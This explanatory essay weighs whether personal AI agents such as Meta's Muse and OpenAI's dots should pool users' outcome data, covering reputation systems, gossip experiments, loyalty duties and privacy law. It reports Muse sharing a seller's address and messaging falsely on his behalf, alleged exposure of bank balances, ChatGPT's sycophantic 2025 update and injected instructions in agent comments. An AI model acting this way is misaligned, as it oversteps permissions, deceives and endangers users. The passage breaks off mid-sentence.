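# Should personal AI agents share their users' outcome data with other agents?

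## What outcome data is and what agents could share

A personal AI agent is software that acts for one person over time, for example by searching, booking, buying or negotiating. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, it carries out the whole task and is often still running when the result comes in. Over months it builds up outcome data, which is a record of what it chose for its user, what the other party promised, and how things turned out.

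That record could also help other people. Someone looking for a plumber, a hotel or a physiotherapist could learn from the experience of thousands of strangers if the strangers' agents shared it. But those strangers would be revealing part of a detailed record of their lives, and the person relying on it would have to trust reports that someone may have had a reason to falsify. Online marketplaces have had a version of this problem since they began collecting seller ratings. Personal agents make it larger because they collect far more than a star rating and can share it without anyone having to write a review.

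A report is an agent's statement to others about one outcome, given as a score, text or both. The rated party is the seller, service, tool, agent or person the report is about. A pool is a store of reports from many users' agents.

### What the agents of late 2026 do

Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States in September 2026 and in Britain in November. According to Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse*, the agent opens a browser, fills out forms and negotiates, for example to sell a car for more money or lower a bill. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) also lists grocery orders and calls to customer service. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, but according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), the user must approve each purchase, even if they have already connected the shop and saved a payment method.

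OpenAI followed on 29 September with always-on agents called dots (OpenAI, *Introducing dots*). Each dot works from its own cloud computer and browser, and plugins connect it to over 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Their jobs include arranging travel and budgeting (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). On 2 December OpenAI opened dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide, and Plus and Pro users in the US can approve a dot's purchases through a ChatGPT wallet (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

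Agents like these come across outcomes that never reach review sites, which hold only what customers took the trouble to write. In one use that OpenAI advertises in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. The dot then has the price paid, the later price, the shop's stated policy and probably the shop's answer. Muse can pay through Link, a wallet built by the payments company Stripe. Link's protections cover lost or damaged goods, price drops and returns, so an agent that handles a claim learns which goods arrived broken. An agent that phones customer service has a record of the complaint. An agent with access to a calendar can tell whether its user ever went back to the same dentist, which may be a more honest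 sign of the user's opinion than anything they would post. Users also make passing remarks ("not that hotel again") that they would never bother to publish.

Meta has built Muse to keep users' data separate. Each Muse runs on its own cloud machine, which no one else's agent can reach, and a second agent on that machine, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. An agent can still disclose its user's information to outsiders. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that Muse gave a stranger a Toronto user's home address. Meta also lets people opt out of having their interactions train its AI models, which implies that the interactions of those who don't opt out may be used for training. Meta may therefore already be pooling some users' experience.

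### Satisfaction and kept promises

An agent can score an outcome by the user's satisfaction or by whether the provider kept its promises, and the two scores can disagree. Suppose a physiotherapist warns a runner that a knee will need four months to heal. After eight weeks it still hurts and the runner is unhappy, but the therapist has kept every promise. Another practice guarantees a cure in three weeks, and its patient recovers in eight and is delighted. The second practice scores higher on satisfaction despite breaking its promise.

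Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*, built this distinction into a simulated shopping market where language models played every role. In each round of the main experiment, six platforms each proposed one product with a sales pitch. The user's agent ranked the proposals and showed the user three, and the user bought one or declined. Two platforms stressed evidence and limitations, two struck a balance, and two exaggerated, using confident and selectively positive language without inventing product facts. After a purchase, a model compared the pitch with a simulated review of the product and stored a judgement of how well the review supported the pitch, with a short note of the evidence. A drawback that the platform had admitted beforehand did not have to count against it. The agent kept the ten latest entries for each platform and consulted them in later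 rounds.

Without these records, the exaggerating platforms took 73 to 78% of the first places in the agents' rankings, although they made up only a third of the market. With the records, their share fell to 36 to 41%. Users were also more likely to buy a product that suited them. Each simulated shopper was based on a real customer, and purchases of the item that customer had bought and rated highly rose by 5.8 percentage points. This change was much smaller than the one in the rankings, since a user can pick from any place on the list.

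Every record in this experiment stayed with one user's agent, but each agent had many outcomes to learn from. The twelve simulated users went through 1,200 rounds in each product category, or about a hundred each. Someone who buys video games every week might approach that number, but nobody sees a hundred physiotherapists, so agents may still need to share records. Hong and colleagues also point out that such evidence is selective, because an agent learns only about the options its user took up, and that a working system would have to distinguish an option with few recorded outcomes from one with bad outcomes.

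### A town with 20 physiotherapy practices

In a hypothetical town, 1,000 people use personal agents and 20 practices offer physiotherapy. Each user has had one course of treatment, and the patients are spread fairly evenly, so there are about 50 outcomes for each practice. Eight weeks after the first appointment, each agent asks its user only whether they are better. It has to ask because it can't tell from the user's inbox whether a knee has recovered.

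Together the agents have 1,000 answers, but an agent on its own has only one, about one practice, and none about the other 19. Practitioners use the term "cold start" for the period when an agent has too little experience of a rated party to judge it. A lone agent couldn't get past this period soon enough to help its user, who wants the knee fixed now, because trying the remaining practices at eight weeks each would take almost three years.

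A yes or no is crude. Many sore backs mend without help, so one recovered patient is poor evidence that the treatment worked. The next patient needs to know whether people at one practice recover more often than similar people at another, and judging who is similar requires details about each patient. An agent would have plenty of them. The record below is invented, but an agent could pick up every line in it while booking and paying for a course of treatment.

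| Part of the record | Example | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, home address, age 43 | High: it ties every other line to a person |
| Request | "Knee still bad after the operation, can't manage night shifts" | High: health and work |
| Options considered | Four practices, two too expensive | Moderate: it gives away the budget |
| Choice | Practice 7, with the therapist's name | Low without the patient's name, but it concerns a third person |
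| Promise | Running again within eight weeks, $60 a session | Low |
| Appointments | Six Tuesdays at 7.30 in the morning | High: where the patient is, and when the home may be empty |
| Payment | $360, of which the insurer refused half | High: finances and insurance |
| Aftermath | One complaint about lateness, no further booking | Moderate |
| Outcome | Better after eight weeks: yes | High with a name attached, low without one |
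| User's remarks | "Nice man, but he spent an hour on his divorce" | High, and mostly for the therapist |

Other agents could make good use of the choice, the promise and the outcome, but these three lines would be far more useful with the request. Someone who has just had knee surgery, for example, wants to hear about others recovering from the same surgery. The request is the most useful line for judging whether a result applies to another agent's user, but it is also among those the patient would least like to see shared.

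### What an agent might send

At most, an agent could share the full record, which is every line of the table, with or without the name. The receiving agent could then look for patients who resemble its own user and investigate questions that nobody thought of when the record was made. But it would also receive personal details such as the patient's night shifts, insurer and divorce.

A report is much shorter. It may be a bare score, such as "Practice 7, better after eight weeks: yes", or a sentence, such as "The sessions started late but the knee recovered." Scores are easy to add up, and an operator can turn them into a reputation score, a number used to predict how a rated party will perform. Text includes the reasons, which matter to a patient who minds waiting more than most, but it also tends to include details about the person it came from.

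An agent can instead contribute to an aggregate, meaning a count, an average or an update to a shared model, computed over many users so that nobody should be able to recover a single report from it. The patient's yes is added to a total, and other agents learn only that 31 of the 50 patients at Practice 7 got better. The operator can also add a little random noise to the total, which is the basis of a guarantee called differential privacy. Other agents can't find out how many of the 31 had knee operations unless someone counted them separately from the start.

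In practice these forms shade into one another. A long enough text is a full record under another name, and a total over two patients is hardly a total at all, since either of them can subtract their own answer and read off the other's.

### Tools, firms and people

The stakes also depend on who or what is being rated. Much of what an agent learns is about tools and online services, such as a booking page that loses its session or a payment form that rejects foreign cards. These reports need to contain almost nothing about the user, and an agent that doubts one can often test the page itself in about a minute. In *OpenAI's Dots*, an account of the first days with a dot, Voorhees (2026) wished for teams of dots that could hand their work on a project to another team facing a similar issue. Those teams would all have belonged to one user, but a fix for a broken form would work equally well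 for other users.

Reports about firms can make people lose their livelihoods. If five of the 50 answers about Practice 7 are false recoveries, its recovery rate rises from 62% to 72%, which may be enough to send the next patients there instead of to an honest competitor. Other agents can't check the reports quickly, because a check takes eight weeks and requires a patient with a bad knee. Firms at least usually know that customers rate them, and they can respond.

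People are in a weaker position than companies. When Muse sells its user's car, the buyer may be a private person, and an agent could also keep notes on a tenant, a babysitter or a date. Someone with a bad report may never learn that it exists, and cannot start again under a new name as a company can. The distinction is harder to draw in physiotherapy, where a report on a practice with a dozen staff is about a firm, but a report on a therapist who works alone is about that person, however the form classifies it.

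### Four answers

Supporters of an open pool want agents to publish their reports where any other agent can read them. Others want agents to share nothing, so that outcomes stay with the user's own agent, as they did in the simulated market. A third camp would let agents share only totals and averages, so that the town learns how each practice performs without learning about any patient. A fourth proposal is a data cooperative, an organisation owned by the people whose data it holds, which decides for them how others may use the data.

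These camps differ partly in what they value, but much of their disagreement is about facts. They disagree about how much better a patient in the town would choose with 1,000 outcomes instead of one, whether a neighbour or an employer could work out from the shared data who had the knee operation, and whether Practice 7 could add fake recoveries to the pool. They also disagree about whether agents would report honestly, and often enough, when their own users gain nothing by it. If all 20 practices can read the same pool, it is also disputed whether they would use it to compete harder or to match each other's prices and turn away patients who heal slowly.

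## The case for an open pool that any agent can read

Supporters of an open pool note that agents keep relearning what other agents already know. If a booking page drops its session, every agent that visits the page discovers this alone, and its user bears the consequences. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* that almost all agent memory belongs to one agent or one organisation. Yet much of it consists of facts about services that everyone uses, such as which ones fail and which return stale numbers.

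They also make the stronger claim that no agent can build up trustworthy knowledge of its surroundings by itself. An agent that gets a wrong answer from a database can't tell whether the database is unreliable or the error was a one-off, and finding out takes many independent observers. Chard and colleagues give the example of an agent that assembles a dataset of possible superconductors by querying a materials database, downloading records of preprints, calling a unit converter and running some code. It may never have used any of these services before, but plenty of other agents have, and their experience may be more recent than anything it remembers.

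Researchers built reputation systems for web services long before AI agents existed. According to Chard and colleagues, those systems never got beyond prototypes because they lacked raters. Agents use services all day and can record their reasons as they go, so raters should no longer be scarce.

The argument for an open pool is stronger for software than for physiotherapy. Chard and colleagues collect reports on data sources, tools and other agents, and they expect strangers to find these reports useful because what an agent observes is a property of the service, not of the caller. A server outage, for example, affects every caller. But recovery from a knee injury depends on the patient as well as the practice, and a report from a 20-year-old footballer may be of little use to a 43-year-old who works nights. Similarly, the refund an agent obtains depends on what its user bought, when, and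 how hard the agent pushed. A pool of such outcomes therefore needs more reports than a pool about tools, and more detail about each person. Mistakes also do more harm, since a patient misled about a practice loses two months and $360.

### How Cairn turns reports into a score

Chard and colleagues have built a working pool called Cairn. An agent checks a rated party's record before dealing with that party, and sends in a report afterwards. Anyone can read the pool without an account, but an agent needs a key to write to it.

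Each report contains a score *s*, which follows a written rubric based on what the agent observed and runs from 0.0 for a harmful interaction to 1.0 for a flawless one. The report also has a weight *w*, which is 1.0 if the agent used the service and 0.5 if it only inspected it. The agent can also describe its task, give its reasons, explain how the service failed, and separately rate qualities such as accuracy, speed, cost and safety. An add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, automates the reporting by passing each tool call and part of its result to a small language model, which writes the report.

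For each rated party Cairn keeps two tallies, α for good experiences and β for bad ones, and both start at 1. When a report arrives *t* days after the previous one, Cairn first reduces whatever the tallies have gained, halving it for every three days that have passed, and then adds the new report:

$$\alpha \leftarrow 1 + (\alpha - 1)\,2^{-t/3} + ws \qquad\qquad \beta \leftarrow 1 + (\beta - 1)\,2^{-t/3} + w(1 - s)$$

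When an agent asks for a reputation score, Cairn reduces the tallies again to allow for the time since the last report, and calculates

$$\mu = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta} \qquad n = (\alpha - 1) + (\beta - 1) \qquad c = \frac{n}{n + 3} \qquad \text{score} = c\mu + (1 - c)\tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here μ is the average experience, *n* is the amount of evidence that hasn't yet faded, and *c* is the confidence that this evidence justifies. The last formula pulls the score towards 0.5 when confidence is low, which statisticians call shrinkage. With full-weight reports it gives these results:

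| Reports on the rated party | α | β | μ | Confidence *c* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One, fully negative | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.458 |
| Ten, all perfect | 11 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| The same ten, three days later | 6 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| The same ten, eight weeks later | 1.00 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

A single angry report therefore lowers a new service's score only slightly, and ten glowing ones don't raise it to the maximum. Cairn always returns the confidence along with the score, so an agent can distinguish a service that nobody has rated from one that many agents found mediocre. When an agent asks for recommendations, Cairn leaves out any service with a confidence below 0.3. All of this assumes that most reporters are honest, and in the paper's own simulations the scores became unreliable once most were dishonest.

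The fading makes sense for web services, which can break overnight, but it would ruin a pool of physiotherapy outcomes. Suppose the 50 outcomes for Practice 7 in the hypothetical town arrive about once a week for a year. By the time a new report comes in, the older ones count for almost nothing, and all the reports together never count for more than about 1.2 fresh ones. Confidence then peaks at 0.29, just under the cut-off, so Cairn would never recommend the practice, even if all 50 patients had recovered.

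An operator could choose a longer half-life. With a half-life of a year, the same 50 reports would still count as about 36 at the end of the year, and confidence would be 0.92. But if the practice's best therapist left, the score would reflect that therapist's work for many months afterwards. No half-life removes this problem when outcomes are slow and rare, because a change can't show up in the pool until patients have got better or failed to.

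### Searching the pool

An agent often knows what it needs but not who provides it. In that case, Cairn compares the agent's description of its task with the reasons in earlier reports, and ranks the rated parties whose reports are closest in meaning.

Chard and colleagues tested this on Cairn's live pool, which held 933 reports on 218 tools and data sources. They used the task in a report as a search query, hid that report's own reasons, and checked whether the search found the tool the agent had used. In 894 searches, the right tool came first 36% of the time and was among the top five 65% of the time. The top-five figure rose to 84% when they counted closely related web addresses as one tool.

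Services with mostly negative reports were harder to find, making the top five in only 34% of searches, compared with 72% for the others. This happened because an account of a failure resembles the original task less than an account of a success does. A patient who was billed twice may write only about the bill, so a search for help with a knee would miss the complaint. Chard and colleagues warn that agents must not take a service's absence from the results as a sign that it is safe. An agent that looks up Practice 7 by name still gets its score, so the risk is mainly to agents that search only by task.

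Searching by meaning works better the more fully reporters describe their tasks. This is hardly a problem for tools, but it creates another difficulty in health, where describing the task fully means sharing the patient's request.

### Judged quality and popularity

The Cairn team also tried its rubric on Moltbook, a social platform whose members are AI agents. A language model, Gemma-4-31B, scored three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters. About 73% of the agents averaged above 0.65, and 10% below 0.35. The low scorers mostly wrote low-effort or self-promotional comments, though the model also flagged 18 attempts to slip instructions for other agents into a comment.

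These marks were almost uncorrelated with popularity. An agent's average mark had a correlation of 0.02 with its karma, the platform's running total of approval, and 0.03 with its upvotes. Median karma was 117 among the low scorers and 116 among the high scorers. If that holds elsewhere, a pool needs to include judgements with reasons, not just likes.

The study is weaker as evidence that the marks were right, because nobody had acted on the comments and there were no outcomes to check the marks against. A second model, Claude Sonnet, marked 3,306 of the comments, and its marks mostly agreed with the first model's (a correlation of 0.85), but two language models may have the same biases. The marks agreed least on middling comments, and many consumer outcomes are middling, as with the therapist who ran late but fixed the knee.

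### A public record that no company controls

One team runs Cairn, and whoever runs a pool can tamper with it. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) points out that a digital signature proves who wrote a report but can't stop the operator from deleting or withholding it. The paper therefore proposes storing proofs of the reports on a blockchain, a ledger kept jointly by many computers that no single participant can alter.

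Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, already has a standard for such a record. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is designed to let agents from different organisations find and choose one another without any existing trust between them. It has three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number that leads to a public file describing its services. The Reputation Registry stores feedback from clients, and the Validation Registry is for independent checks, such as having someone else rerun the job.

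The first two registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on two other blockchains a few days later. By mid-May they held more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 pieces of feedback, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports that most of the reviewers on each blockchain appeared to be coordinated fakes. The Validation Registry had not yet launched.

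A feedback record names the client and the agent, and gives a number with up to two tags for what it measures, such as uptime or success rate. It can link to a file with the date, the task, the tool and a proof of payment. A client can later mark its feedback as revoked, but the record remains visible, and anyone can attach a reply. This permanence protects critics from operators who want criticism removed, but it is a drawback for a patient who regrets having mentioned surgery.

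De Rossi and colleagues wanted identities that an agent could take anywhere and that nobody could censor. In the version on Ethereum's website, they call the feedback a "public good" and expect competing services to compute scores from it. The blockchain company BlockEden.xyz (2026) reports that Crapis also leads an Ethereum Foundation team that wants agents to pay and coordinate without intermediaries, and wants AI not to depend on a few large companies. On this view, a company that owned the only pool could decide which sellers agents hear about.

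*ERC-8004* leaves scoring out of the standard. In the forum discussion, its authors argued that nobody would decide whom to trust from a single piece of feedback, and that everyone would want to filter and weight the reports in their own way. Several participants agreed. One warned that putting too much into one score would encourage monopoly, and another said that trust depends on who is trusting whom, and with what. The authors had also considered requiring proof of payment with feedback, but they made it optional because some services are free and some payments happen elsewhere.

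An earlier version of ERC-8004 accepted feedback only from clients whom the rated agent had authorised. Later in the *ERC-8004* discussion, a group of commenters objected that this rule would discourage feedback without keeping out fakes. The version that Xiong and colleagues studied bars only an agent's own owners and operators from rating it. Another commenter doubted that ratings could predict anything, since the same agent given the same task twice rarely produces the same result. That is a good reason to distrust a single report, but a pool is meant to estimate how often results are good, which requires many varied reports.

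The harder problem is deciding which reports belong together. Chishti and colleagues propose a separate "reputation card" for each type of work, with strict checks counting for more than superficial ones. In their example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, and another has completed 30 expert-checked security audits with an 85% success rate. A single score would favour the first agent even for a security audit, whereas separate cards would favour the second. They have not tested the scheme. Applied to Practice 7, it would mean one card for knees and another for backs, each with fewer reports. If the practice's 50 patients were split evenly over five complaints, a newcomer would be relying on reports from ten of them.

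### Experiments with gossip

A pool might also change how rated parties behave, since sellers have a reason to keep promises if they know other buyers will learn about broken ones. Two groups have tested this with language models playing games in which each player gains by exploiting the others but all do better if everyone cooperates.

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, put 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini through three games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player who betrays a cooperating partner gets 5 points and the partner gets none, while mutual cooperation earns each 3 and mutual betrayal 1. In another, agents decided whether to join an energy-saving programme. In the last, investors handed money to trustees who might not return the agreed share. With the reputation system, called RepuNet, an agent wrote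 down an opinion of each partner after every encounter and decided whether to deal with that partner again. It could also gossip about the partner to others. Over the last five rounds, the average rates of cooperation were:

| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
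| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputation made an enormous difference to cooperation, but agents that relied only on their own encounters cooperated almost as much as those that also heard gossip. The 20 players met repeatedly, so each agent soon had first-hand experience of the partners it needed, which a patient choosing among 20 practices doesn't have. About 90% of the gossip was also positive, and a pool with that skew would be poor at warning people.

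In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study cooperation without repeat encounters. In their main game, a donor can give up an amount *c* so that a recipient gains a larger amount *b*. The two never meet again, so the recipient can't return the favour, but each donor becomes a recipient in the next round. Without public information, a selfish donor should always refuse. If recipients announce what donors did, and donors help only those who have never refused, then a donor who gives loses *c* now and gains *b* one round later. When a player values the next round at γ times the present one, giving is worthwhile if γ*b* is at least *c*. This gossip makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because refusing is still the best reply if everyone ignores what recipients announce.

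Zhu and colleagues ran the game with eight language models and a γ of 0.99. Without gossip, six of the models never gave anything, and the other two gave 8% and 36% of the time. With their gossip system, ALIGN, all eight gave between 60% and 100% of the time. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 went from never giving to always giving. When the agents knew which round would be the last, like a seller who plans to close next month, reasoning models mostly refused to give even with gossip. The theory predicts this because a reputation can't bring future benefits in the final round, so agents have no reason to give then, which removes the reason to give in the round before, and so on back to the first.

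When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a bare 0 or 1, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had agreed in advance which number was good. Even with that agreement, several models did worse than with full messages. This supports pooling text as well as scores. Shared gossip also raised welfare in a simulated market where sellers chose the quality of what they sold.

These results show that language models can use shared reports to reward good conduct and avoid cheats. They are much weaker evidence about whether a pool would help someone choose a physiotherapist. In the donation game, the donor fully controls whether to give, and the recipient knows the outcome at once. A patient waits eight weeks for a result that the therapist only partly controls, and a bad result may come from an honest practice that takes on difficult knee cases. Such gossip could discourage Practice 7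 from promising a cure in three weeks, but the games don't include the problem of working out which practice suits which patient.

### Pooling reports about AI systems

People could also use a pool to monitor the AI systems they rely on, including their own agents. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose that anyone affected by a particular system should be able to report a bad experience with it. An administrator would combine the reports over time and act when a pattern emerged. The administrator could be the company that runs the system, an organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, or an outsider, such as a regulator or a campaign group.

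Dai and colleagues cite OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT, which made it flatter users, endorse conspiracy theories and encourage some people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not caught the problem in advance, and withdrew the update about a week later, after complaints had spread on social media. They think the complaints were effective partly because the failures were funny or shocking enough to go viral. An unremarkable fault that affects only a few users would need a proper reporting system.

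Dai and colleagues take the American system for reporting adverse events after vaccination as their model. Doctors first noticed heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination in individual patients. Analyses of the pooled reports later helped show that the added risk was concentrated in younger men. No single case could have revealed that pattern, and finding it required the patients' age and sex. By contrast, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, and Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action that came from studying the complaints together.

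Personal agents could improve on both systems. People file reports when something goes wrong, so an administrator has to estimate how many others had no trouble. Agents that reported every outcome would supply that number. But Dai and colleagues' proposal doesn't require everyone to be able to read the reports. A hospital could collect its doctors' complaints about an AI note-taker, find that it keeps making mistakes in visits about pregnancy complications, and warn the doctors without showing the reports to anyone outside.

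## The case for keeping outcomes with the user's own agent

A patient who tells an agent about a bad knee wants an appointment, and hasn't asked the agent to tell other people how the treatment went. People who want agents to share nothing argue from cases like this that an agent should work only for its user, and that information should stay in the setting where the user gave it. They also point out that one person's data can expose others who never agreed to share anything. Users may lose little if agents don't share, since in one experiment agents with only private histories chose nearly as well as agents with shared ones.

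### What a loyal agent owes its user

Researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, want agents to meet duties that the law already places on people. Their joint project, *Loyal Agents*, defines the duty of care as an obligation to take reasonable care not to cause others foreseeable harm. The duty of loyalty requires company directors and employees to put the company's interests above their own, and the researchers want agents to put the consumer's interests first in the same way. An agent would be careless if it mentioned a patient's night shifts in a report on Practice 7, and disloyal if it sent the report because its maker earned money from the pool.

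These definitions don't settle the case where the maker gains nothing and a stranger gains a lot. Under the stricter test in Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems*, a loyal system prevents the misuse of consumers' data for any purpose that doesn't directly benefit them. A patient whose knee has healed gains nothing directly from their agent's report on Practice 7. Other people's reports may help that patient next time, but the patient could read those in an open pool without contributing.

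*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) comes closest to the question of helping strangers. It argues that the companies that build and run agents should use the data they collect only to carry out the user's instructions, and should get informed consent for anything else, such as advertising or model training. It compares using data without consent to a lawyer using what one client has said to benefit another, which breaches the duty of loyalty even if the first client is never harmed. By that reasoning, a company that passes on a patient's result without asking is in breach even if nobody ever connects the result with the patient.

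One reason to forbid even harmless sharing is that a rule requiring proof of harm would rarely catch anyone. Users can't see what their agent sends, and Genasci Smith and colleagues note that breaches of loyalty would typically harm each person too little to justify a lawsuit. They also say that American law doesn't yet impose this duty of loyalty on agent companies and that courts are unlikely to create it, so imposing it would take legislation or regulation. A draft bill that Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026 would set a weaker test. It would prohibit agents from conduct that benefits the agent's side to the user's detriment, which would still allow a harmless report about a physiotherapist.

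### Asking the user

One reply is that the agent can ask its user for permission. People give blood and write reviews to help strangers, and some may want to share their results for the same reason. An agent that refused to pass on a result its user wanted to share would be ignoring an instruction. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept informed consent as a ground for other uses of data, so their version of loyalty rules out only sharing without that consent.

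Meaningful consent is harder to get. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), a Muse user can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. But Meta's executives acknowledged that people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex. An agent that records twenty outcomes a week would wear its user out by asking about each one. If it asks once for everything, the user has to guess what it will learn over the following years. Users can't fully undo a mistake either. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, says in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) that people can cut off an agent's access later but can't take back what it has already seen.

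MyTerms (P7012), a standard developed at the engineering association IEEE, is meant to let people set the terms themselves. According to ProjectVRM, a group that promotes tools for customers to manage their dealings with companies, a nonprofit publishes a list of standard, machine-readable agreements. The customer picks one and presents it to a company, which accepts or declines. Both sides then keep identical records of the decision, which they can use in an audit or a dispute. The basic agreement lets the company provide its service but not track the customer or pass data to others, and the two sides can add further agreements.

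Nitin Badjatia, a business writer quoted by ProjectVRM, expects customers' agents to use such agreements to tell companies why the customer bought a product and whether it solved the problem. This is outcome data, but it goes to the company rather than to other people's agents. The operator of a pool could sign similar terms. A patient might let the agent share the name of the practice and a yes or no on whether they recovered, forbid it from sharing anything in the request, and require deletion after two years. The agent could then check each report against these terms without asking the patient again.

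However, a contract binds only those who accept it. Readers of an open pool like Cairn don't need an account, so they haven't agreed to any terms. MyTerms would suit a pool whose readers have to sign before they see any reports. MyTerms also depends on companies accepting terms they didn't write. ProjectVRM predicts they will because they could drop their cookie notices and reduce their legal risk.

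### The setting in which the user spoke

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that people don't mind information being shared as long as it is shared in the way they expect in that setting. A patient expects a doctor to describe an illness to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. Judging a disclosure by this theory means asking who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared, such as in confidence or in exchange for something. A new practice needs justification if it changes any of these in a way that breaks the norms of the setting.

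In the physiotherapy record, the patient mentioned the knee operation and the night shifts to get suitable treatment, so a therapist can read about them without breaking any norms. If the agent puts the same sentence in an open pool, anybody can read it, including the patient's employer, and it is no longer confidential. Sharing the remark about the therapist's divorce is worse, because the therapist told it to a patient in a treatment room and has no relationship with the agent. Patients do tell their neighbours things like "Practice 7, better after eight weeks: yes", but the main difference from an open pool is that they choose which neighbours to tell.

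It is doubtful that agents can follow such norms, given what happened to Matt Robb, a Toronto technology reviewer, in late September 2026. Robb let Meta's Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listing for a keyboard. Arntz (2026) reports in *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home* that Robb had entered his address as the pickup location and approved automatic replies. Muse agreed a price with a buyer, gave out the address and arranged a visit, all without asking or telling Robb, he says. The buyer turned up late at night, when Robb wasn't there. Sataua reports that Muse sent the buyer a message from Robb's account saying he was.

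Meta began an investigation, and Sood (2026) noted in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. Arntz thinks an agent may treat permission to reply as permission to share an address or agree to a meeting. Nissenbaum's questions help locate the mistake. The recipient and the type of information were both normal, since sellers often give buyers their addresses. The terms were wrong, because a seller normally gives the address after accepting an offer and choosing a time to be at home. Robb's settings didn't include that condition, perhaps because a human helper wouldn't have needed to be told. A user who agrees to "share outcomes to help others" leaves just as many conditions unstated.

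The keyboard sale shows that an agent can misjudge what its user would want even in an ordinary transaction, though one sale can't show how often this happens, and no pool was involved. In November 2026 Montana's attorney general announced a multi-state investigation of Meta after reports that its Muse agent may have made a more serious mistake by showing people other users' bank balances, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026). If those reports are right, keeping data out of a pool isn't enough to keep it private.

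Defenders of sharing can use Nissenbaum's theory too, because she accepts a new flow of information if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one. The purpose of health care is to make people well, and telling the next patient which practices succeed plausibly serves it. This would justify sending results to patients with similar injuries. But insurers and employers could also read an open pool, and it's much harder to see how the same purpose would justify sending results to them.

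### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains rules close to both ideas. A company must specify why it is collecting personal data, may not later use the data for an incompatible purpose, and needs a legal ground for each use. If that ground is consent, the consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. A company that refused to book appointments for anyone who wouldn't contribute data to a pool would struggle to show that consent was freely given, because it doesn't need the pool to make a booking.

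The GDPR forbids the use of health data unless a listed exception applies, and for a pool run by an agent company the most likely exception is explicit consent. The category is broad. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice held that it covered a Swedish church volunteer's statement on a web page that a colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time for medical reasons. The court also held that the exemption for purely personal activities doesn't cover publishing something to an unlimited number of people. It was applying an older law, but the GDPR kept both the category and the exemption. Information about a named patient's knee in an open pool would be hard to distinguish from what the volunteer published.

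A patient who withdraws consent can generally demand deletion, but even revoked feedback stays visible under ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for agent feedback. A report that names a therapist is also the therapist's personal data, and the patient can't consent on the therapist's behalf. The operator would need another legal basis, most likely that its legitimate interests and those of its readers outweigh the therapist's.

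The GDPR does not cover truly anonymous information, so it applies to a report only if someone could trace the report back to a patient. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, but its proposal kept explicit consent as a condition for using health data.

### How one person's data expose another

Consent rules protect the person who is asked for consent. VoxEU's *can we have too much data* recounts that in the Cambridge Analytica scandal, about 270,000 Facebook users installed a personality quiz, and the company behind it eventually inferred detailed information about more than 50 million people. Most of those people had never been asked. Personal agents create a similar problem, since their memories may hold details about users' friends, family and contacts who don't use an agent themselves. Krištopaitytė (2026) raises this concern about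 Muse in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*.

An agent can expose people without mentioning them. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a platform that buys data from users who resemble one another. Suppose Ana and Ben are nurses on the same night shift, and the platform wants to predict how likely each nurse's knees are to fail. The platform's uncertainty about each nurse is its expected squared error, which starts at 1. Each nurse's data are a signal with as much noise as information. The squared correlation between the two nurses, ρ², is 0.8.

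If only Ana shares, the platform's uncertainty about her falls by 0.5. If only Ben shares, its uncertainty about Ana still falls by ρ²/2, which is 0.4. If both share, the total reduction for each of them is

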